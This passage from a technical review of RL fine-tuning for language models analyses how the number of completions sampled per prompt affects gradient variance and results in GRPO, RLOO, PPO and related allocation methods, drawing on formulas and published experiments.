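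After generating about the same number of completions, the run with 512 per prompt was ahead by 0.6 points in maths, 0.6 in code and 1.3 on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and other reasoning tasks. It also took less time, because the hardware generated completions twice as fast when many of them shared a prompt. Over the whole training process, the number of completions processed per hour rose by about half.

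Several other settings changed along with $K$. The number of prompts per step fell from 512 to 128, but each step still trained on eight times as many completions. Liu and colleagues scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, raising it by a factor of 2.8, and report no run at the higher rate with 16 completions. A higher learning rate alone may help a model that has stopped improving. Both versions also discarded groups in which every answer was right or every answer was wrong. With 512 completions, 62 per cent of the generated completions passed this filter, compared with 41 per cent with 16, so the larger groups gave about 50 per cent more usable training data for the same amount of generation.

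In a paired test on more than 10,000 problems, the larger groups led by 0.33 percentage points, with a p-value below one in a million. The test accounts for the choice of problems but not for differences between training runs, and each method had only one run. Scores also fluctuated within a run. On the algorithmic puzzles, which contribute the most to the Reasoning Gym lead, the run with 16 completions rose from 55.3 to 58.2 and then fell to 55.6. Half of the final lead in maths comes from the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems.

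The experiment also does not show where the gains level off, because it tested no value between 16 and 512. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and, based on a simulation, expect each further increase to help less.

### Right answers that the sample misses

Their theoretical case for large groups concerns the answers that a group doesn't contain. In their model, the policy chooses a single token, and each token has its own logit, the number that the softmax function converts into a probability. Sampled right tokens earn $R_c \ge 0$, sampled wrong tokens earn $R_w \le 0$, and tokens outside the sample count as zero. Let $Q_+$ and $Q_-$ be the total probabilities of all right and all wrong tokens. One update then changes $Q_+$ in proportion to

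$$(R_c-S)\,Q_-A + (S-R_w)\,Q_+B + S\,(Q_+U_- - Q_-U_+).$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sums of squared probabilities of the sampled right and wrong tokens, $U_+$ and $U_-$ are the same sums for the unsampled tokens, and $S$ is the probability-weighted sum of the sampled tokens' rewards. The first two terms can't be negative, but the third can, for example when $S$ is positive and the sample misses high-probability right tokens. A token with probability $p$ contributes $p^2(1-p)^K$ to the unsampled sums on average, so the third term goes to zero as $K$ grows.

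Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 updates with 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 were correct. Larger groups increased $Q_+$ faster. Some correct tokens lost probability when groups were small, but none did with 51,200 samples per update.

The harmful third term depends on a simplification, however. The model multiplies each sampled token's effect by that token's probability, which PPO's first gradient step doesn't do. If the advantages $A_j$ of a group add up to zero, as they do after subtracting the group mean, the ordinary policy gradient for the logit of token $i$ is

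$$\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}A_j\big(\mathbf 1[y_j=i]-p_i\big) = \frac1K\sum_{j:\,y_j=i}A_j,$$

where $\mathbf 1[y_j=i]$ is 1 if sample $j$ is token $i$ and 0 otherwise. The logit of a token outside the sample doesn't move. Sampled right tokens go up, sampled wrong tokens go down, and a small step can never reduce the total probability of the right tokens, even with $K=2$. Both of the training methods in the experiment subtract the group mean, so this particular harm can't explain why the smaller groups did worse.

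Larger groups don't necessarily stop an individual right answer from losing probability. Suppose a common right answer has a probability of 0.6, a wrong answer 0.39 and a rare right answer 0.01. If a group contains the first two but not the third, the common answer gains probability and the rare one loses it. The rare answer is missing from 92 per cent of groups of eight, but only 0.6 per cent of groups of 512. Yet even the exact gradient raises the common answer's logit 60 times as much as the rare one's. On average, the common answer then gains slightly more probability than the wrong answer loses, so the rare answer loses probability at any group size. In a language model, all answers share the same parameters, so an update can also directly change the probability of an answer that wasn't sampled.

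### Late gains in content moderation

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* fills in some of the values between 16 and 512. Researchers at Meta used GRPO to train models that decide whether a post violates a policy, and reported these scores on two tasks:

| Task | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 32 | K = 64 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
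| Task 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The Task 2 score levelled off at 32 completions per prompt. The Task 1 score hardly changed between eight and 16 completions, rose from 0.18 to 0.65 between 16 and 64, and then fell to 0.55. The study gives no error bars for these scores, but its confidence intervals for Task 1 are about 0.03 wide in one experiment and about 0.2 wide in another. The fall could therefore be due to chance, though the rise is less likely to be.

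The study also doesn't report what else was held constant as $K$ increased. In a separate experiment on Task 1, increasing the batch from 128 to 1,024 raised recall at 90 per cent precision from 0.18 to 0.81, while batches of 2,048 and 4,096 both gave 0.85. If the batch grew with $K$ in the first experiment, the late rise may be due to batch size.

Another result suggests why small groups might fail on Task 1. When a model answered each of 677 training examples six times, its answers disagreed on only 61. In a small group, the answers to nearly every example would therefore agree, and any signal from those examples would have to come from other parts of the reward, such as the quality of the reasoning. The 61 examples also held most of the useful information, since training on them alone gave an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set.

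### Why the plateau comes at different points

The $1/K$ rule is compatible with the late gains. In the two-answer example, the signal-to-noise ratio of RLOO's gradient rises at least in proportion to $K$ on both easy and hard prompts, but its starting value differs greatly between them.

| Completions per prompt | Ratio, right 20% of the time | Groups with signal | Ratio, right 1% of the time | Groups with signal |
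|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 59% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 16 | 6.7 | 97% | 0.16 | 15% |
| 64 | 28 | 100% | 0.66 | 47% |
| 512 | 227 | 100% | 5.3 | 99% |

The gains level off once the update points mostly in the right direction. In a model with many parameters, going from 16 completions to 64 on the easier prompt raises the ratio from 6.7 to 28, but raises the update's expected cosine similarity with the true gradient only from 0.93 to 0.98. On the harder prompt, the same change raises the ratio from 0.16 to 0.66 and the similarity from 0.38 to 0.63.

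Hard prompts also matter more late in training. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the true gradient in this example is 0.0099, about a sixteenth of its size at 20 per cent. Easier prompts therefore dominate the batch gradient until the policy has mastered them, which may be why 512 completions helped a model that had stopped improving. But very large groups can't make every prompt useful. When Liu and colleagues generated 512 completions per prompt, 38 per cent of the completions still came from groups that were all right or all wrong. The larger groups changed only about a fifth of the prompts from uniform to mixed results.

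With a learned reward model, the pattern is different because even a group with no good answers changes the policy. If the rewards in such a group differ mostly because of the reward model's errors, sampling more completions measures those errors more accurately. This would explain why Hou and colleagues gained more from a better reward model than from four times as many completions, and why a larger batch did not improve dialogue in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

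Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning*, provide indirect evidence that eight completions can already be enough on easier prompts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems with images, using eight completions per question, and in one control run they computed the gradient from a random 40 per cent of the tokens. If the score vectors of different tokens are uncorrelated, as their analysis assumes, this reduces the squared signal to 16 per cent of its original value and the variance to 40 per cent. The signal-to-noise ratio then falls to 40 per cent, about what three completions would give. Yet average accuracy over eight benchmarks fell only from 55.0 to 54.8. Accuracy fell by 5.3 points on one benchmark and rose slightly on six others, and Huang and colleagues don't report repeating the run.

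The number of prompts in the batch matters too. Hou and colleagues reached a plateau at four to eight completions per prompt while using 512 to 1,024 completions per gradient step. The moderation model gained little from batches larger than 1,024, and Wei and colleagues found that GRPO's maths scores, averaged over three runs, stopped rising at the same size. The plateau may therefore depend more on the total number of completions in an update than on $K$. If so, a batch with fewer prompts would benefit from additional completions per prompt for longer.

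## With a fixed number of completions, is it better to use more per prompt or more prompts?

Several of the experiments above increased both the number of completions per prompt and the batch size. With a fixed amount of compute, using more completions per prompt means using fewer prompts. A batch of 512 completions can hold 512 prompts with one completion each, 64 prompts with eight, or eight prompts with 64. For RLOO and GRPO, more completions per prompt improve the baseline but leave fewer prompts to average over. If the baseline comes from somewhere else, more completions per prompt still leave fewer prompts to average over but don't improve the baseline.

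### Noise within prompts and between prompts

Take the gradient estimate from a single completion, with a baseline that depends only on the prompt. Let $w$ be its variance among completions of the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Let $b$ be the variance of the true gradient from one prompt to another (new uses of these letters). Averaging $K$ completions of a prompt divides $w$ by $K$ but leaves $b$ alone, and averaging over $B$ prompts divides both by $B$. Since $B = N/K$,

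$$\text{Var}(\hat g) = \frac1B\Big(\frac wK + b\Big) = \frac{w + bK}{N}.$$

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gradient's variance splits into noise within prompts and noise between prompts, in every direction in parameter space. A new completion reduces the noise within prompts by the same amount whichever prompt it belongs to, but only a new prompt reduces the noise between prompts. With a fixed baseline and a fixed number of completions, one completion per prompt therefore gives the lowest variance.

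The formula treats the prompts in a batch as independent draws, but many training runs shuffle a set of prompts and go through it without repeats. In those runs, a batch with too many chemistry questions leaves too few for later batches, so the differences partly cancel over a full pass. The noise between prompts may therefore matter less to a whole run than to a single update.

### The best group size for RLOO

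The next formula doesn't come from a paper. It combines the split above with the earlier result that RLOO's variance within a prompt is $w/(K-1)$ if rewards are independent of score vectors:

$$\text{Var}(\hat g_{\text{RLOO}}) = \frac KN\Big(\frac{w}{K-1} + b\Big) = \frac1N\Big(\frac{wK}{K-1} + bK\Big).$$

We can rewrite the bracket as $w + b + \frac{w}{K-1} + b(K-1)$. The product of the last two terms is always $wb$, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives

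$$K = 1 + \sqrt{w/b}.$$

If $w = 49$ and $b = 1$, the best group size is eight. The table gives the variance in units of $1/N$, along with the variance for a perfect baseline that needs no extra completions.

| Completions per prompt | RLOO | Perfect baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 51 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 53 |
| 8 | 64 | 57 |
| 16 | 68.3 | 65 |
| 64 | 113.8 | 113 |

RLOO's variance is within 9 per cent of its minimum for any group size from four to 16, so a rough estimate of $w/b$ is enough to choose a group size. With two completions per prompt, the variance is 56 per cent above the minimum because each baseline is a single reward. With 64, it is 78 per cent above because the batch holds only an eighth as many prompts as it would with groups of eight.

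The independence assumption affects the numbers in the answer but not its form. Gong and colleagues' exact formula for a single prompt leads to a best group size of $1+\sqrt{c/b}$, where $c$ is their $c$ averaged over prompts. For long completions, $c$ is close to $w$, as in the two-answer example with 100 irrelevant tokens.

*GradAlign* reports how well two estimates of the same problem's gradient agree, which allows a rough guess at $w/b$ for a real model. If the paper's similarity score behaves like the component of a problem's gradient along one fixed direction, scores from two separate samples of $K$ completions should have a correlation of $b/(b+w/K)$. The reported correlations of 0.30, 0.49 and 0.79 then imply that $w$ is 75, 133 and 136 times $b$, and that the best group size is between 10 and 13. These estimates cover one direction of the gradient in a 1.5-billion-parameter model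 trained only on maths problems. A mixture of subjects would probably have a larger $b$, which favours smaller groups.

### Baselines that need no extra completions

In the table, a perfect baseline with one completion per prompt gives a variance of 50, while the lowest variance for RLOO is 64. With such a baseline, reducing variance is no longer a reason to sample a prompt more than once.

The baseline can be imperfect. If it differs from the prompt's mean reward by $e$, the variance with one completion per prompt is $(w + e^2v + b)/N$, where $v$ is the mean squared length of the score vector. RLOO's minimum variance is $(w + b + 2\sqrt{wb})/N$, so one completion per prompt has lower variance whenever $e^2v < 2\sqrt{wb}$. In the example, the baseline can be off by about half the standard deviation of the reward. For a prompt with a success rate of 20 per cent, a prediction of 40 per cent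 would be good enough.

PPO's critic can supply such a baseline. Wei and colleagues' PPO, which drew one completion per prompt, outperformed GRPO when both had few completions per update, as this comparison would suggest if the critic was reasonably accurate. But PPO-M slightly outperformed PPO-S with the same number of completions, which suggests the opposite. Grouping five completions per prompt raises the between-prompt term from $b$ to $5b$, so if a better-trained critic explains PPO-M's lead, it must have lowered $e^2v$ by more than $4b$.

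Another option that takes less compute is to estimate each prompt's expected reward from its earlier completions. As Choi and colleagues describe it, Xu and Ding's *Single-Stream Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps a running estimate of this kind and needs no groups. If the policy didn't change, averaging eight earlier rewards would give a variance of 56.1 in the example, lower than RLOO's best. But the policy changes between visits, and a new prompt has no earlier rewards. Choi and colleagues point out that the method therefore samples many completions of every prompt before training starts, and that without them the estimate becomes useful only after several passes. InstructGPT's prompts came up about eight times each, but with a very large dataset most prompts may come up only once.

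Choi and colleagues' own method, POISE, predicts the baseline from the policy's internal activations. A linear regression estimates the success rate from three inputs: the average activations over the last tokens of the prompt, the average over the last tokens of the reasoning, and the policy's uncertainty about the tokens it produced. The policy already computes these inputs while generating the completion, so the prediction takes almost no extra compute.

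Activations from the reasoning carry more information than those from the prompt alone, but they can also reveal whether this particular completion is right. A baseline near 1 for right answers and near 0 for wrong ones would leave every advantage close to zero and cancel the signal. POISE avoids this by sampling two completions of each prompt and predicting the baseline for each one from the activations of the other. The completions are independent, so the gradient stays unbiased. In the example, using two completions per prompt instead of one would raise the variance only from 50 to 51.

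In a test on maths problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, POISE raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 25.8 per cent to 50.1. When each completion supplied its own baseline, accuracy reached only 40.7. A version that used only the prompt's activations needed one completion per prompt, so it covered twice as many prompts, but it scored 47.5. A more accurate baseline apparently helped more than doubling the number of prompts. PPO with a critic and one completion per prompt scored 49.3, so POISE's lower compute use is a stronger reason to choose it over PPO than its accuracy.

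All of these results use pass-or-fail rewards. Choi and colleagues leave open whether activations can predict the graded, noisier rewards of ordinary RLHF. With a learned reward model, the predictor would also have to learn the arbitrary differences in reward level between prompts, which subtracting a group mean removes.

### Experiments with a fixed number of completions

Choi and colleagues also measured how the allocation affects noise. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for 20 steps with either one completion per prompt or eight completions for each of an eighth as many prompts. Both runs used the same fixed baseline, which was each prompt's success rate, calculated beforehand. Calculating the exact gradient variance takes too much compute at this scale, so they estimated it from the running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient that the Adam optimiser keeps. At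 every step, the estimate was higher with eight completions per prompt. The difference was larger when the prompts came from several subjects than when they were all maths problems, as we would expect if different subjects produce gradients in different directions.

The experiment used a fixed baseline, which doesn't improve with a larger group, so it measured only the effect of having fewer prompts. It therefore doesn't show that GRPO should use smaller groups. The formula already implies that having fewer prompts can't help when the baseline is fixed, and the experiment adds evidence that the harm is large enough to detect.

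Their main training runs come closer to testing the whole trade-off. They trained two models on six kinds of task, giving every method the same compute. DAPO, the GRPO variant mentioned earlier, drops groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong. The scores are averages over 17 benchmarks.

| Method | Completions per prompt | Qwen, 4 billion parameters | OLMo, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
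| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

RLOO with two completions per prompt did about as well on average as DAPO with eight. By the formula, groups of two and eight have equal variance when $w$ is seven times $b$. That ratio is far below the rough estimate for maths alone, though a mixture of six kinds of task could have it. But the scores may not be sensitive to this much noise, and DAPO differs from RLOO in more than its group size. There were also large differences in both directions on individual benchmarks. On the Qwen model, DAPO led by 6.5 points on the 2025 AIME, while RLOO led by 6.1 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

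During the Qwen run, the variance estimate was lowest for POISE, higher for RLOO and highest for DAPO. The comparison between POISE and RLOO is informative because both used two completions per prompt and differed only in the baseline. The comparison with DAPO is less informative because DAPO replaces groups that don't contribute to the gradient with groups that do, which increases both the size of the average gradient and its variance. DAPO's signal-to-noise ratio could therefore be better than its variance suggests.

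In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of completions in a whole run instead of in each update. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to play the video game Snake, shown as a grid of text symbols. Each update used one group of completions, so larger groups meant fewer updates. After 25,600 completions on the easiest level, the average return was 0.824 with groups of 32 and 0.585 with groups of 512. Groups of 32 also did better on the two harder levels.

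The run with groups of 32 made 800 updates and the run with groups of 512 made 50, at the same learning rate. In a separate set of runs at that learning rate, groups of 32 had already reached a return of 0.587 after 6,144 completions, or 192 updates. The larger group therefore needed about a quarter as many updates to reach the same return, but each update used 16 times as many completions, so it needed about four times as many completions in total.

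Higher learning rates did not clearly favour large groups, even though a more precise gradient can support bigger steps. In the shorter runs, raising the learning rate fivefold took groups of 32 from 0.587 to 0.900. At ten times the original rate, groups of 512 peaked at 0.613 on the easiest level and then collapsed to 0.015. Creus Castanyer and colleagues ran each condition only once and note that group size and the number of updates change together in this design.

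The experiment is also weak evidence on whether to use one prompt or many, because the completions in a group played different instances of the game, so a group of 512 contained 512 different situations. It mainly compares many small updates with a few large ones. BroRL found the opposite result, with 512 completions per prompt doing better than 16 after a fifth as many updates, but its model had stopped improving before the comparison began. Small, frequent updates may be better while progress is easy, and more precise updates may be better once the remaining prompts are hard.

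### Practical reasons for larger groups

Apart from its effect on variance, sampling more completions per prompt can save compute, because the generator can process each prompt once and reuse the result for all its completions. With prompts of 2,000 tokens and completions of 500, generating 512 completions means processing 1.28 million tokens if every prompt is different, but only 384,000 with eight completions per prompt. With prompts of 200 tokens and completions of 8,000, the saving is only about 2 per cent. Saving compute is therefore a much stronger reason to group completions when summarising long documents than when solving short maths problems. A small dataset is another reason to group, because with 1,000 problems, using more prompts per batch soon means repeating them.

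With a fixed total number of completions, hard prompts mostly do not need large groups, although another common argument says they do because a group must contain both right and wrong answers to learn from. If the success rate is 1 per cent, a batch of 512 completions contains about five right answers whatever the group size. In groups of two, 99 per cent of those right answers are paired with a wrong answer, so each gets an advantage of 1. Small groups therefore rarely waste the rarer outcome. They waste many completions when the two outcomes are equally likely, since half of all pairs then contain two right or two wrong answers. The term $wK/(K-1)$ already includes this loss.

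With pass-or-fail rewards, groups of two also remove the difference between GRPO and RLOO. A pair with one right and one wrong answer has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO gives the two answers advantages of 1 and −1, as RLOO does. Dividing by the standard deviation can't favour very easy or very hard prompts, because every pair that contributes to the gradient has the same standard deviation.

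Larger groups also give methods such as PF-PPO and PODS more completions to choose from. When generating completions takes much less compute than training on them, larger groups can be worthwhile even if using more prompts would be better for the same number of trained completions.

### Giving some prompts more completions than others

So far every prompt has received the same number of completions, but some need more than others. Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of a one-completion gradient estimate for prompt $i$, and $n_i$ the number of completions it gets. The noise within prompts is then proportional to

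$$\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i}.$$

Giving prompt $i$ one more completion lowers this sum by about $\sigma_i^2/n_i^2$. If this reduction were larger for one prompt than for another, moving a completion to the first prompt from the second would lower the sum. At the best allocation the reductions are therefore equal, so $\sigma_i/n_i$ is the same for every prompt, and the number of completions $n_i$ is proportional to the standard deviation $\sigma_i$.

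For example, take two prompts with standard deviations of 3 and 1, and 16 completions to split between them. An equal split gives a summed variance of $9/8 + 1/8 = 1.25$. Splitting them 12 to 4 gives $9/12 + 1/4 = 1$, which an equal split would need 20 completions to reach. The update has to average over each prompt's completions before it averages over prompts. Otherwise, the prompt with more completions would get more weight.

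Making the number of completions proportional to the variance goes too far and does no better than an equal split. It would split the 16 completions 14.4 to 1.6, and the sum would be $0.625 + 0.625 = 1.25$ in both cases. Whenever $n_i$ is proportional to $\sigma_i^2$, every prompt contributes the same amount, and the total equals that of an equal split.

DynaMO, which Fang, Lin and colleagues propose in *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026), may have this problem. They derive the standard deviation rule, but their algorithm allocates completions in proportion to $p(1-p)$, estimated from each prompt's past successes and failures. They treat $p(1-p)$ as a stand-in for the standard deviation of the gradient, although under the usual independence assumption it is proportional to the variance. Any gain would then come only from the limits on how many completions a prompt can receive, which pull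 extreme allocations back towards the middle. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 32.7 per cent on six maths benchmarks when trained with DynaMO and 29.0 per cent with GRPO. But DynaMO also changes the advantages of individual tokens, so these scores don't show whether the allocation helped.

Nguyen and colleagues use the square root. Minimising their formula for RLOO gives

$$n_i = 1 + \text{constant}\times\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

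VIP gives each prompt one completion for the baseline and divides the rest in proportion to the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. It must set these numbers before generating any completions, so it predicts each prompt's success rate from recent results on prompts with similar text. It also gives every prompt at least three completions. If two prompts with success rates of 50 and 1 per cent share 16 completions, the formula gives about 13 to the first and three to the second, which lowers the variance by 31 per cent compared with an equal split.

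This allocation gives the hard prompt three completions instead of eight, which lowers its chance of producing any right answer from 8 per cent to 3 per cent. The gradient remains unbiased, but Nguyen and colleagues cite other methods that give difficult prompts more completions. In one comparison on the 2024 AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 3.4 per cent with equal allocation, 6.8 per cent with a rule called inverse accuracy, which presumably favours hard prompts, and 9.7 per cent with VIP.

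Nguyen and colleagues compared VIP with equal allocation on three models, with both RLOO and Dr. GRPO. The next table shows the average accuracy over these six combinations.

| Average completions per prompt | AIME 2024, equal | AIME 2024, VIP | AIME 2025, equal | AIME 2025, VIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 16 | 9.9 | 12.6 | 4.9 | 6.8 |

They describe the improvement as consistent. In the 24 comparisons behind these averages, VIP was ahead in 19, tied in two and behind in three. In a separate test, where a 3-billion-parameter model learned to use a search tool, VIP raised the share of exactly right answers on two question sets by 2.5 to 7.2 percentage points. Predicting the success rates and choosing the allocation added only about 1 per cent to the training time.

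Lower gradient variance may not explain these gains. With equal allocation, going from 8 to 16 completions per prompt roughly halves the noise within prompts, yet average accuracy fell slightly on both tests. If halving the noise didn't help, a smaller reduction from better allocation shouldn't have helped either. VIP may have worked for another reason, such as training more on completions of moderately difficult prompts. The gains could also be due to chance, since each AIME test has only 30 problems and all 12 comparisons per test use the same ones.

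### Dropping prompts after a few completions

A simpler way to allocate completions unequally is to stop sampling prompts that look uninformative. *SPEED-RL* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) first generates a few completions per prompt, typically four, and drops the prompt if all are right or all are wrong. The remaining prompts receive 20 more completions, and the update uses all 24. This can drop many prompts. In a sample of 1,000 problems from a common maths dataset, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 50 attempts on 34 per cent of the problems, and a 7-billion-parameter one did so on 26 per cent.

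Their justification links a prompt's success rate $p$ to its signal-to-noise ratio. For RLOO with $N$ completions of one prompt (at least three) and a success rate below 25 or above 75 per cent, they prove that

$$\text{SNR} < 4N\,p(1-p).$$

The two-answer example shows why. With the true mean reward as baseline, its signal-to-noise ratio is $p(1-p)/(1-2p)^2$ for one completion. When $p$ is below 25 per cent, $(1-2p)^2$ is greater than $1/4$, so the ratio is less than $4p(1-p)$. The same holds by symmetry above 75 per cent. A real model is never less noisy than this example, because differences among the right answers, or among the wrong ones, only add variance. RLOO's estimated baseline also can't reduce the variance below that of the true mean. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the ratio is therefore at most about 0.04 per completion, and it takes at least 25 completions to reach one.

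Zhang and colleagues show that, with a fixed step size, the guaranteed improvement from one update is proportional to $1 - 1/\text{SNR}$, so no improvement is guaranteed when the SNR is below one. If the step size can be reduced to suit the noise, the same argument gives a guaranteed improvement of $\text{SNR}/(1+\text{SNR})$ times what would be possible without noise, or 9 per cent at an SNR of 0.1. Hard prompts therefore yield less improvement per completion, but they are still useful.

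Screening saves most of the completions that a dropped prompt would have used. If half of all prompts fail the screen, each accepted prompt requires eight completions for screening and 20 more afterwards, or 28 in total. DAPO generates a full group before deciding whether to drop it, so it would use 48 completions per accepted prompt if the same half failed. Screening also changes the objective. A prompt with a success rate of 1 per cent passes only 4 per cent of the time, so training concentrates on moderately difficult prompts. Zhang and colleagues prove that a policy which solves every prompt is still optimal under the changed objective, but the proof doesn't establish how long the hardest prompts will take to learn. BroRL instead used its extra completions to find rare successes that small groups miss.

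In the preprint's experiments, screening reached a set accuracy 1.1 to 6.1 times as fast as the same method without it, and 3.3 times as fast on average. These speed-ups are measured in hours of training, not in the number of completions. According to a September 2025 note now at the start of the preprint, it contains an issue under investigation, and its results and conclusions may change. The speed-ups might change as a result, but the bound won't, because the two-answer argument is enough to establish it.
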